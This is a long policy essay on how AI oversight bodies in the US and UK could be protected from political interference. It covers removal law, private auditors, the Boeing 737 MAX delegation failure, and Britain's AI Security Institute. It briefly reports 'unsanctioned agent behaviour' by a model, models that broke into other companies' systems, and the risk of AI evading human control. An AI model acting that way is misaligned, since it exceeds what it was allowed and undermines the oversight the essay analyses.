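Wilf-Townsend (2026) concludes in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* that the ruling removes one of the most popular designs for AI governance. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed that an "independent oversight body" license AI developers, and industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress in 2023. Congress could still set up such a body, with five commissioners and staggered terms, but a president could dismiss any commissioner who licensed a company the president disliked or refused a licence to one the president favoured.

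Congress would also have to think harder about how much power to give the agency. When the court finds a removal clause unconstitutional, it usually deletes the clause and leaves the agency's powers alone, so legislators who give broad powers to a panel of experts are giving them to the president. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, made this point in a separate opinion and urged courts to enforce limits on how much lawmaking Congress can delegate. If they do, an AI law would have to specify which models need a licence and what risks justify refusing one. That is difficult for a technology that changes every few months. It is also close to the opposite of the AI Now Institute's advice to let a new agency interpret ambiguities.

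The majority opinion leaves some room for a testing body. It contrasts the power to sue companies with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which officials can use to help Congress legislate. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, already works this way. The president cannot dismiss its head, who serves for 15 years. If Congress moved the AI testing centre into a similar office, the White House could not lawfully order the centre's staff to stop publishing, as it did in June. But the office could not license or sue anyone, and the court declined to say exactly where the line between the two kinds of power falls.

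The justices also left open whether members of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, can keep their protection from removal. The Regulatory Review's *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service* (2026) treats this as one of the main questions the ruling raises, and the dissenters complained that the majority gave no principle for answering it. A tribunal that heard appeals from AI developers might qualify as a specialised court.

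### The protections that remain

Sixteen years before the ruling, Rachel Barkow (2010) argued in *Insulating Agencies* that lawyers paid far too much attention to protection from dismissal. She studied agencies that protect a scattered public against a well-organised industry. She found that the industry often gets its way through budgets, appointments and other agencies, and recommended safeguards against those routes. Most of these safeguards remain lawful, but agency heads now know that the president can dismiss anyone who uses them in a way he dislikes.

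Levy funding is the safeguard that depends most on who runs the agency. Barkow recommends fees on the regulated industry because they free an agency from both Congress and the White House budget office. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010, has an even more secure source of money, the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court made the bureau's director removable at will in 2020. In February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would take no money for the next quarter, although nobody had cut its funding. New York's levy for its AI office has the same weakness.

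A law can also require an agency's leaders to have particular expertise. Two of the five members of the board that oversees company auditors must be certified accountants, and the members of a board on nuclear weapons facilities must be "respected experts" in nuclear safety. Such rules stop a president from appointing a donor with no relevant knowledge, but the president can still choose the one expert in 50 who shares the White House's view. A president can also leave the post empty and have another official fill in, as the director of NIST did at the testing centre.

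Custom can still lead presidents to defer to experts. Tech Policy Press' *The Supreme Court’s Decision in Trump v. Slaughter Is Misguided* points out that presidents could always dismiss the head of the FDA, yet usually left its scientific decisions to specialists. No law required this restraint. A new AI agency would not have the decades the FDA had to establish such a custom, or a public that notices failures the way it notices bad medicines.

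A president would find it harder to suppress an agency's findings quietly if the law required their publication. Barkow counts the ability to produce politically powerful information among an agency's defences. In August 2025 Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after it published weak employment figures. The figures were already public, and in September the bureau published another weak report on schedule. Its release dates are known in advance, so a missing report would attract news coverage. The testing centre had no such schedule. A law could require it to publish a result for every major American model within, say, 60 days of the model's release, withholding technical details that would help attackers. The White House would then have to break the law publicly to suppress a finding.

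Civil service rules protect the people who do the testing. Unlike the head of the agency, a career scientist who is dismissed for refusing to alter a result can appeal. But this protection is also in doubt. In court, the government accepted that the logic of its argument extends to lower-ranking officers and perhaps to career staff. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the ruling could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees. In April 2025, the administration had already proposed removing normal job protections from about 50,000 career posts that influence policy.

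State enforcement is the option hardest for a president to undermine, because a president cannot dismiss a state's attorney general. Barkow gives the example of the mutual fund industry in the early 2000s, when some traders were exploiting out-of-date prices at the expense of ordinary savers. The practice was widespread and well known, but the SEC acted only after New York's attorney general had brought a case under state law. New York's and California's AI laws could work the same way. However, Congress can override them, and the federal government has threatened the states' grants.

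A president can also use White House review to weaken an agency's rules before they take effect. Independent agencies such as the NRC were exempt until Trump ended the exemption by executive order in 2025. The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court's ruling supports the order. Supporters value a second look at the costs. Barkow thinks review usually makes rules weaker, because companies, unlike the public, have the money and access to lobby the White House.

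All these protections require legislation from Congress. Nicholas Bagley's reply to Barkow, *Agency Hygiene* (2010), warns that "we might wait a very long time" for Congress to reform existing agencies. Protecting a new AI agency would be easier, since legislators could include the safeguards from the start.

### Private verifiers in three versions

The main alternative is to have independent verifiers check developers. Before the ruling, supporters of this approach mostly argued that private bodies can pay higher salaries than the government and change their methods faster. Wilf-Townsend adds that private bodies are harder for a president to control. In February 2026 Anthropic refused contract terms that the Pentagon wanted. Defense secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign firms, and a federal court blocked the measures.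 The June export controls followed. An official who can punish one developer this way can also favour another, so people who want stricter rules have as much reason to worry as the companies do.

Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed the most ambitious version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper ways of reaching the same level of safety, and the government would revoke the licence of any that fell short.

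The plan works only if the government can tell a good regulator from a lax one. A decade without an AI catastrophe would be little evidence of a regulator's quality, so developers could safely choose the least demanding regulator. American banks could once make a similar choice by changing their charters to switch between the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Both agencies relied on fees from the firms they supervised for funding, and Barkow describes how they competed for business by overriding state laws that protected the firms' customers. Congress abolished the thrift office after the 2008 financial crisis.

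Dean Ball, who later helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, proposes a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to certify developers. A certified developer could not be sued when a customer misused its model to harm someone, unless the developer had been reckless or deceitful.

The offer of legal protection limits how strict the standards can be. Suppose a developer expects lawsuits over misuse to cost it $100 million a year on average. It will join if meeting the standards costs $60 million a year, and stay out if they cost $150 million. So the certifier cannot demand precautions that cost more than the lawsuits would have, even if those precautions would prevent $1 billion of harm. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of lawsuits is weakest for the largest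 catastrophes. Victims of misuse would also lose their claim against the one party likely to have the money to compensate them.

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), by David Manheim, Sammy Martin and colleagues, argues that any fixed standard for AI audits will soon be out of date, so a permanent board should keep revising the methods. The nearest working example is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. It writes the rules for auditors and inspects their work. A compulsory levy funds it, and its members may not practise before it for a year after they leave. But the president has indirect power over the board. The SEC appoints its members and has been able to dismiss them at will since a 2010 ruling, and a president can now dismiss the SEC's commissioners.

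| | Regulatory markets | Ball's private governance | Audit board on the accounting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses the verifiers | The government | The government | The board |
| Who pays them | Developers, which must hire one | Developers that choose to join | Developers pay their auditors, and a levy pays for the board |
| Who is liable for harm | The developer, as now | The developer, except for most misuse by customers | The developer, as now, and auditors for negligent work |
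| Who can stop a model | A private regulator, under the rules its customers must accept | Nobody, though a certifier can withdraw the legal protection | Nobody, unless a law makes a clean audit a condition of release |

In all three versions, the developer pays the people who check it. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a two-year experiment on 473 factories, they assigned auditors to half of them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report a factory as compliant when it was not, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The problem has a known remedy, but it would end the competition for customers that Hadfield and Clark's plan relies on. A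 levy could pay for AI audits, and an official or a lottery could assign them. But with only a handful of large developers and few qualified auditors, the same auditors would soon be checking the same developers again.

Some states have started without waiting for Congress. Besides the Illinois audit law, Connecticut has a pilot programme for state-approved verifiers.

A president would still have some power over private verifiers. Courts may require a government agency to supervise any private body that Congress gives regulatory power, and the president can dismiss that agency's head. Wilf-Townsend wants the agency to keep the final say, for accountability, but suggests long licences that officials could end only through a formal process, which would make political interference slower and more visible. Wilf-Townsend also accepts that a badly designed private system could be worse than a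 good public agency.

### What happened when Boeing's employees certified its aircraft

Aviation has used private checking for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers approve parts of their employers' designs on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft best, and the FAA could never hire enough engineers to replace them. For a long time the results were excellent. Large American passenger airlines had no crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025.

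The FAA, like the old Atomic Energy Commission, had a conflict in its mandate. A 1958 law required it to promote aviation as well as regulate it. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people aboard, and critics blamed the dual role for weak supervision of the airline. That October Congress removed promotion from the FAA's mandate and made safety its highest priority. But the legislators who negotiated the final text wrote that they meant to address the public's perception of a conflict, not to require any change in how the agency worked.

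The conflict returned under rules the FAA adopted in 2005, which let manufacturers choose and manage the employees who acted for the agency. Boeing eventually had about 1,500 of these employees, supervised by an FAA office of about 45 staff. The FAA at first kept most of the certification work on Boeing's 737 MAX, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

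The Boeing 737 MAX had a new automatic system, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing did not mention the system in the pilots' manual. In October 2018 a faulty reading set it off on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and 189 people died. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying. In March 2019 the same thing happened in Ethiopia and killed 157 more.

The House transportation committee found that some of Boeing's authorised employees knew of problems but did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected. Congress had added to the pressure through a law, signed 24 days before the Lion Air crash, that required the FAA to set performance goals including "full utilization" of delegation.

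The FAA gave way to pressure even though its 1996 mandate had put safety first for more than 20 years. Measuring the agency by how much work it delegated, and leaving 45 people to check 1,500 others, was enough to cause this without any amendment to the mandate.

Congress changed the arrangement in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and must review novel safety-critical features before it delegates work on them. Managers who interfere with these employees face fines, and the FAA may no longer pay its own staff bonuses for meeting certification deadlines. The reform helped only partly. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new 737 MAX in flight, and the next month an expert group reported that Boeing could still retaliate against its authorised employees through their pay.

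An outside auditor is more independent than a Boeing engineer, because a developer can end the auditor's contract but cannot block a promotion. The difference is smaller if the auditor has only three possible clients. The FAA also kept the power to ground every 737 MAX in the country, which it used three days after the second crash, when it finally decided the plane was unsafe. Most of the AI proposals include no similar power.

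### Who lets the evaluators in

Boeing's authorised employees could at least examine the aircraft, while AI evaluators usually have to ask the developer for access to its models. METR, a non-profit that measures how well models work on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. Even a friendly approval process gives the developer a veto, and an evaluator that publishes embarrassing findings may not get early access to the next model.

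*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, argues that an auditor who can only type questions and read the answers will miss faults visible in the model's internal workings or training records. Developers have good reasons to guard these, because a stolen model is dangerous and valuable, but an auditor could examine them on the developer's premises, as bank inspectors do at banks.

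A legal right of access would therefore help evaluators more than a licence would. The Supreme Court's ruling would not prevent Congress from creating this right, because Congress would be placing a duty on the developers. The right would also protect evaluators against the government, which in September 2026 asked American labs to withhold new models from the British institute.

### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's outline

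On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A month later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants mandatory risk assessments, testing by outsiders and evaluators who work inside the labs. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

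Amodei's plan would apply earlier than the draft bill. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, while Amodei's plan also covers training, before a model is finished. This matters because several of the models that broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026 had not been released. The waiting period could also slow the labs. If a lab builds a much stronger model every 120 days and cannot make up the lost time, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to 210 days.

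Safety advocates called Anthropic's leaked draft bill weaker than the main AI bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). One reason is that evaluators would need no licence. A developer could hire an inexperienced or friendly firm, and officials would have no licence to revoke after a bad audit. Obernolte and Trahan's broader draft bill would have the federal testing centre certify the verifiers. But since the ruling, any federal licence also gives the White House power over who may criticise a model. Congress could reduce both dangers by writing the qualifications into the law and assigning auditors at random.

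The court test is harder to assess. The government would have to prove its case while the developer holds most of the evidence, and the word "imminent" seems to exclude dangers that build up slowly. A model that makes it somewhat easier to design a biological weapon might cause a catastrophe in three years or never. But a federal judge is the only person in the process whom the president cannot dismiss. Had such a test applied to the June export controls, the administration would have had to show a judge its reasons for shutting off Anthropic's models. Congress could let an agency stop a model immediately for 14 days, the usual limit for an emergency court order, and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The agency could then act in time, and a president acting on a grudge could keep a model shut off for only two weeks unless a judge agreed to extend the order.

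Critics also objected that the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The details matter because state enforcement is the safeguard hardest for a president to remove. If Congress replaced the state laws with a federal system whose head the president can dismiss, a single dismissal could weaken enforcement nationwide.

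Axios reports that David Sacks made the opposite complaint about Amodei's plan, calling it "regulatory capture". Anthropic would gain from rules that it helped to write and that later rivals would have to meet. But capture also requires harm to the public, and Sacks would have to show that outside tests and a wait of two or three months cause such harm. The charge fits the draft bill better, since the bill's unlicensed evaluators and demanding court test would make supervision easier on the companies.

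## Proposals for a British AI regulator separate from the AI Security Institute

The British Parliament can create an AI regulator by ordinary statute and forbid ministers to dismiss its head without cause. It faces no obstacle like the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Two parliamentary committees called for a statutory AI regulator in the autumn of 2026. Both had to consider the AI Security Institute, which already has much of the technical skill a regulator would need but no power over the companies whose models it tests.

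### The institute and its place in government

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study and test frontier AI, not to approve models. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* records that the institute would not designate any system "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Officials said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* notes that the change followed signs that ministers were losing interest in safety, including Britain's refusal to sign an international agreement on AI. But ministers still considered people losing control of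 AI a danger. In a 2025 letter to Parliament about the institute, Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote that the government had to consider risks from the models themselves as well as from malicious users.

The institute began as part of the science and technology department. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes* shows that the Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is meant to "unlock the opportunities [AI] holds for growth". The institute's findings may now reach the prime minister sooner, but its staff look for flaws in AI for a department that wants the rest of government to use more AI. No statute sets out the institute's duties, so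 a later prime minister could move it again or change its purpose.

Funding has been a smaller problem. The institute receives roughly $80 million a year and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but the government has not published the institute's share.

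The institute gets early access to models through voluntary agreements with the developers. In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that Britain was the only country outside the United States that could examine almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Within a month Anthropic released a model that the institute had not seen.

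### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September 2026. American organisations tested it before release, but the AI Security Institute did not. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

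Anthropic has not explained why it did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the AI Security Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the closest it came to giving a reason, a line in its launch announcement saying the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" while the company worked with the American government to widen access. British officials feared a protectionist shift among American companies.

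Pressure from Washington is the most likely explanation. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how export controls in June barred all foreign nationals, including cyber defenders in allied countries, from using Anthropic's earlier models. In September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked for new models to be withheld from the institute. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an official said that American review before British access had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Yet the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. Either the policy was looser than the official claimed, or American agencies had already finished reviewing that model.

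The institute had also recently published findings about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. Nobody has shown that it lost access to the next version because of those findings, but testers who need a company's goodwill have to consider that possibility whenever they report an embarrassing result.

MPs had seen the weakness early. In May 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, asked the government to name any developer that refused the institute access before release. Naming can shame a secretive company, but it has little effect on one whose own government has asked it to refuse.

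### What the two committees want

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published its report on 14 September 2026. It wants a new AI law and a single independent body, established by statute, to oversee AI companies. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the body would:

- act as the central place to report concerns about AI
- monitor harms and risks
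- issue codes of practice
- set transparency requirements
- impose sanctions on companies.

The law would place heavier duties on riskier systems and ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques and the improper use of biometric data. Everyone in the supply chain would have to check for unacceptable risks to human rights, with duties that depend on their role and how serious the risk is. The plan resembles the EU's AI Act and would cover an employer's recruitment software as well as a frontier model.

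The House of Commons business committee concentrated on high-risk systems and the companies that develop them. It published *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe* in November, after hearings in which developers assured MPs that they would not release unsafe models. MPs also heard that each company applies its own safety threshold and judges whether it has met it. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, summarises the report. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, and a new regulator with the power to:

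- require independent verification of a developer's safety claims
- pause high-risk training and testing
- delay or prohibit the deployment of a system
- suspend a service when its risks cannot be controlled.

The power over training and testing would cover unreleased models, such as several of those involved in the summer's break-ins. The committee also wants developers to report incidents and near misses, and to reassess a system whenever its capabilities, safeguards or uses change materially. Models that anyone can copy would need extra safeguards because their release cannot be reversed.

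### Who sets the limit, who tests and who enforces

The business committee proposes that ministers, who answer to Parliament, decide what risks society should accept. The institute would supply technical evidence, and the new regulator would enforce the resulting requirements.

Suppose ministers decide that no developer may release a model that gives an untrained person more than a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen. The institute tests a model in trials with volunteers and estimates the chance at 3%, so the regulator forbids its release until the developer adds safeguards. The institute then runs another trial and estimates the chance at 0.8%, and the regulator allows the release. If the developer thinks the 1% limit is too strict, it has to persuade ministers to change it. If it disputes the 3% estimate, it has to challenge the institute's evidence, and if it thinks the regulator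 has misapplied the limit, it can go to court.

This would supply the stated risk appetite that the National Audit Office found missing, and give the regulator political cover.

The plan deals with some kinds of growth pressure much better than others.

| Pressure | Effect of the business committee's plan |
|---|---|
| A developer refuses to let evaluators examine a high-risk system | The law would require meaningful access |
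| A minister wants one company's model approved | The regulator would make the decision, and could resist if the law protected its head from dismissal |
| A minister wants to hold back a bad test result | The institute would still answer to ministers, though an independent verifier might find the same flaw |
| A minister wants to weaken the regulator through its budget | The outcome would depend on whether Parliament gave it a levy or a settlement lasting several years |
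| A minister wants to permit more risk | The minister could loosen the limit |
| Ministers put off setting a limit | The regulator would have nothing definite to enforce |

Ministers' power to loosen limits is the largest gap in the protection against growth pressure. In the example, a minister could raise the limit from 1% to 5%, and the regulator would have to approve the original model without the extra safeguards. This could happen without anyone pressuring an official or suppressing a finding. Ministers would be most tempted to raise the limit when a developer had already spent billions on a model that failed the test, or had offered to build a data centre in a marginal constituency.

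The chancellor has a similar power over the Bank of England's inflation target. But if a chancellor raised that target to 5%, bond investors would react within minutes and the government would pay more to borrow. A minister who loosened an AI limit would face no comparable market reaction.

Delaying the definitions that the regulator would enforce would be easier still. The business committee found ten weaknesses in British safeguards, the first being that nobody has defined unacceptable harms or risk thresholds. If Parliament created the regulator and ministers then spent three years consulting on definitions, companies would have no firm limit to meet during that time. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because standards and guidance were late.

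### Making limits harder to loosen

Parliament could write the limits into an Act, so that ministers would need a new Act to change them. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, introduced a private member's bill of this kind in September 2026, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, the bill would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can displace or evade the human authorities responsible.

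Such a limit is hard to fix in advance because the definition depends on what a system could do to the authorities, and a regulator would have to judge that before the system had done it. A more precise limit, such as an amount of computing power, would be easier to apply but could be out of date within a year. Private members' bills also rarely become law, and this one lacks government support.

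A lighter constraint would be a statutory rule that no change takes effect until ministers have published the institute's advice and their reasons for accepting or rejecting it. This would build on the business committee's view that companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence and with what right of challenge. Ministers could still make the changes they wanted, but they would have to do so publicly.

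A vote in Parliament would go further, although neither committee made it a main recommendation. The Climate Change Act 2008 already combines such a vote with published reasons. Ministers set a cap on Britain's greenhouse gas emissions for each five-year period after taking advice from an independent committee. Both houses must approve the cap, and ministers must publish their reasons if it differs from the level the independent committee recommended. Ministers can alter a cap later only if they show that circumstances have changed significantly.

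Parliament very rarely rejects ministers' orders, so a similar procedure for AI would protect the public mainly through delay and publicity. The law could also let ministers tighten a limit at once but loosen it only after a vote, which would suit a danger that may appear suddenly. People who think regulators are already too cautious would reasonably object that limits would tend to get stricter and stay strict. Making each tightening expire after a year unless Parliament renewed it would answer most of that objection.

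### One body or two

The simplest alternative to a separate regulator is to make the institute itself the regulator. ControlAI has proposed this, and would give the institute the power to license companies that develop models above certain thresholds of computing power and general intelligence. Ritchie pointed out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (August 2026) that if the institute identified a serious risk today, it could advise the developer but not compel it to act. If the institute were also the regulator, it could act on its own findings the same day.

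Separate bodies can lose time or ignore each other, as the American testing centre found during the dispute over export controls. A second British body would also need its own experts to understand the institute's work, and would have to compete with the institute and the AI companies to hire them. The EU's AI Office has struggled to hire enough people for one organisation.

The case for separation starts with developers' willingness to speak openly. De Zoete credits the AI Security Institute's early access to "trusted relationships" with developers. Engineers who discuss a half-understood flaw with outside researchers may say much less if those researchers can block the product. A legal right of access would secure the model and the documents, but not these open discussions. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accordingly argues that the AI Security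 Institute should be an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers, not a regulator.

Separation also lets outsiders check the regulator. An agency that has approved a product has a reason to play down later evidence against it, as the FAA may have had when it let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash. If the institute publishes a bad test result and the regulator approves the model anyway, outsiders can see the disagreement. This works only if the institute can publish without permission, so creating a separate regulator but leaving the institute under ministers' control would sacrifice much of the benefit.

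The institute's dealings with Parliament suggest that it needs its own statute in either case. In July 2026 the business committee asked to meet the institute's staff. *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), a letter from the committee's chair, says the request went unconfirmed for almost two months. The date eventually offered fell in a recess, when members would be away.

The two committees also differ on who should make policy. Sobel wants one regulator to "set policy, monitor performance" and enforce the rules, LBC reports. A regulator that set its own policy would be harder for ministers to weaken by changing a limit, but unelected officials would choose how much danger the public should bear. The business committee leaves that choice to politicians and accepts the risk that they will choose badly. That arrangement is easier to defend in a democracy, provided that ministers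 have to make the choice in public.

Computer Weekly reports that some existing regulators told the human rights committee they would prefer a coordinating body to either arrangement, because AI has so many uses. But Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the equality regulator cannot refuse a new AI product, and better coordination would not give them that power. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, compared AI to the medicines industry, which can also do great good and great damage and which no developed country would leave without its own regulator.

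### Safeguards as a growth policy

The business committee presents its plan as a way to raise growth. It calculates from OECD productivity estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It argues that small firms in particular will adopt AI sooner if they trust the safeguards, and that Britain could export its expertise in testing AI.

The British economy produces about £3 trillion a year, so £400 billion would be an increase of around 13%. The £400 billion is an upper estimate of what AI might add, and it does not measure what safeguards would contribute. If the gain built up evenly over ten years, it would grow by £40 billion a year. Safeguards that delayed adoption by a year would leave the gain at £360 billion in year ten, unless they also sped up adoption by about 11% in the other nine years. Trust could plausibly have an effect of that size,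 but the £400 billion estimate is not evidence that it would. The calculation also leaves out any harm that the safeguards prevented.

Ministers accept part of the argument. Narayan told the human rights committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that people too often treat innovation and safety as a trade-off. Ministers and supporters of the argument disagree about whether trust requires a law.

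TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that OpenAI has said it wants governments to impose mandatory safety requirements on frontier developers, with independent assessments and rules for when development should slow or stop. It would prefer democratically accountable standards to the present system, in which the laboratories largely set their own. This is close to the business committee's plan. OpenAI would also gain from it, because a company with billions of dollars can pay for outside testing more easily than a smaller rival that has just reached the frontier. OpenAI also proposes exempting small firms, which would reduce that advantage but not remove it.

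### Burnham's guardrails and the question of a bill

On 30 November 2026, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of Commons committee chairs, that AI was approaching a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself with little or no human involvement. The institute had briefed him in a letter, which he asked it to publish. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the institute was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

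Burnham called for international agreement on four guardrails, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

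Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on these as a "Manchester Compact" at its November 2027 summit, which Britain will host. The institute is to publish draft international standards first. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which is meant to unlock the technology's opportunities and manage it safely.

The second and third guardrails overlap with the business committee's report, but in Britain they remain voluntary. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. The only legislation he promised was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to defend computer systems and requires essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would not let anyone stop the release of a dangerous model.

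The government has not committed to an AI safety bill. ControlAI points out that the government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing when it responded to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the AI growth strategy it adopted in January 2025. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that an MP asked six months later whether the institute would get statutory powers, and the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems. In August 2026 Narayan said ministers would consider binding rules if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public. Ministers have since rejected a legal power to switch off a model in an emergency, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

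Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the government's fullest argument against a British law on 6 December. The head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had just suggested that AI developers must allow independent testing. Reynolds replied that Britain could lose access to models developed in the United States and China if it imposed a legal requirement. In an interview reported in Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, he said that having rules but "no one to regulate" would be as bad as having companies and no rules.

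The events of September support Reynolds in one respect. Mythos 5.1 was not on offer in Britain, so a law covering products sold there would not have reached it. Parliament could require developers to submit all their frontier models before selling any of them in Britain, but a company that Washington had told not to comply might then leave the market, and British firms would lose tools they depend on. But Britain lost access to Mythos 5.1 even though it had passed no such law. The EU's AI Office has been able to demand access since August 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic still do business in Europe. Developers would lose a much larger market by leaving Europe than by leaving Britain, which is a reason for Britain to align its requirements with the EU's.

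Reynolds's objection is also much weaker against the rest of the business committee's plan, because whistleblower protection, a duty to report incidents in Britain and published limits on acceptable risk would not require any company to hand over a model. The government has not yet accepted these measures either. Its deadline for answering the human rights committee passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. By convention, its reply to the business committee is due within two months of the report, in January 2027.
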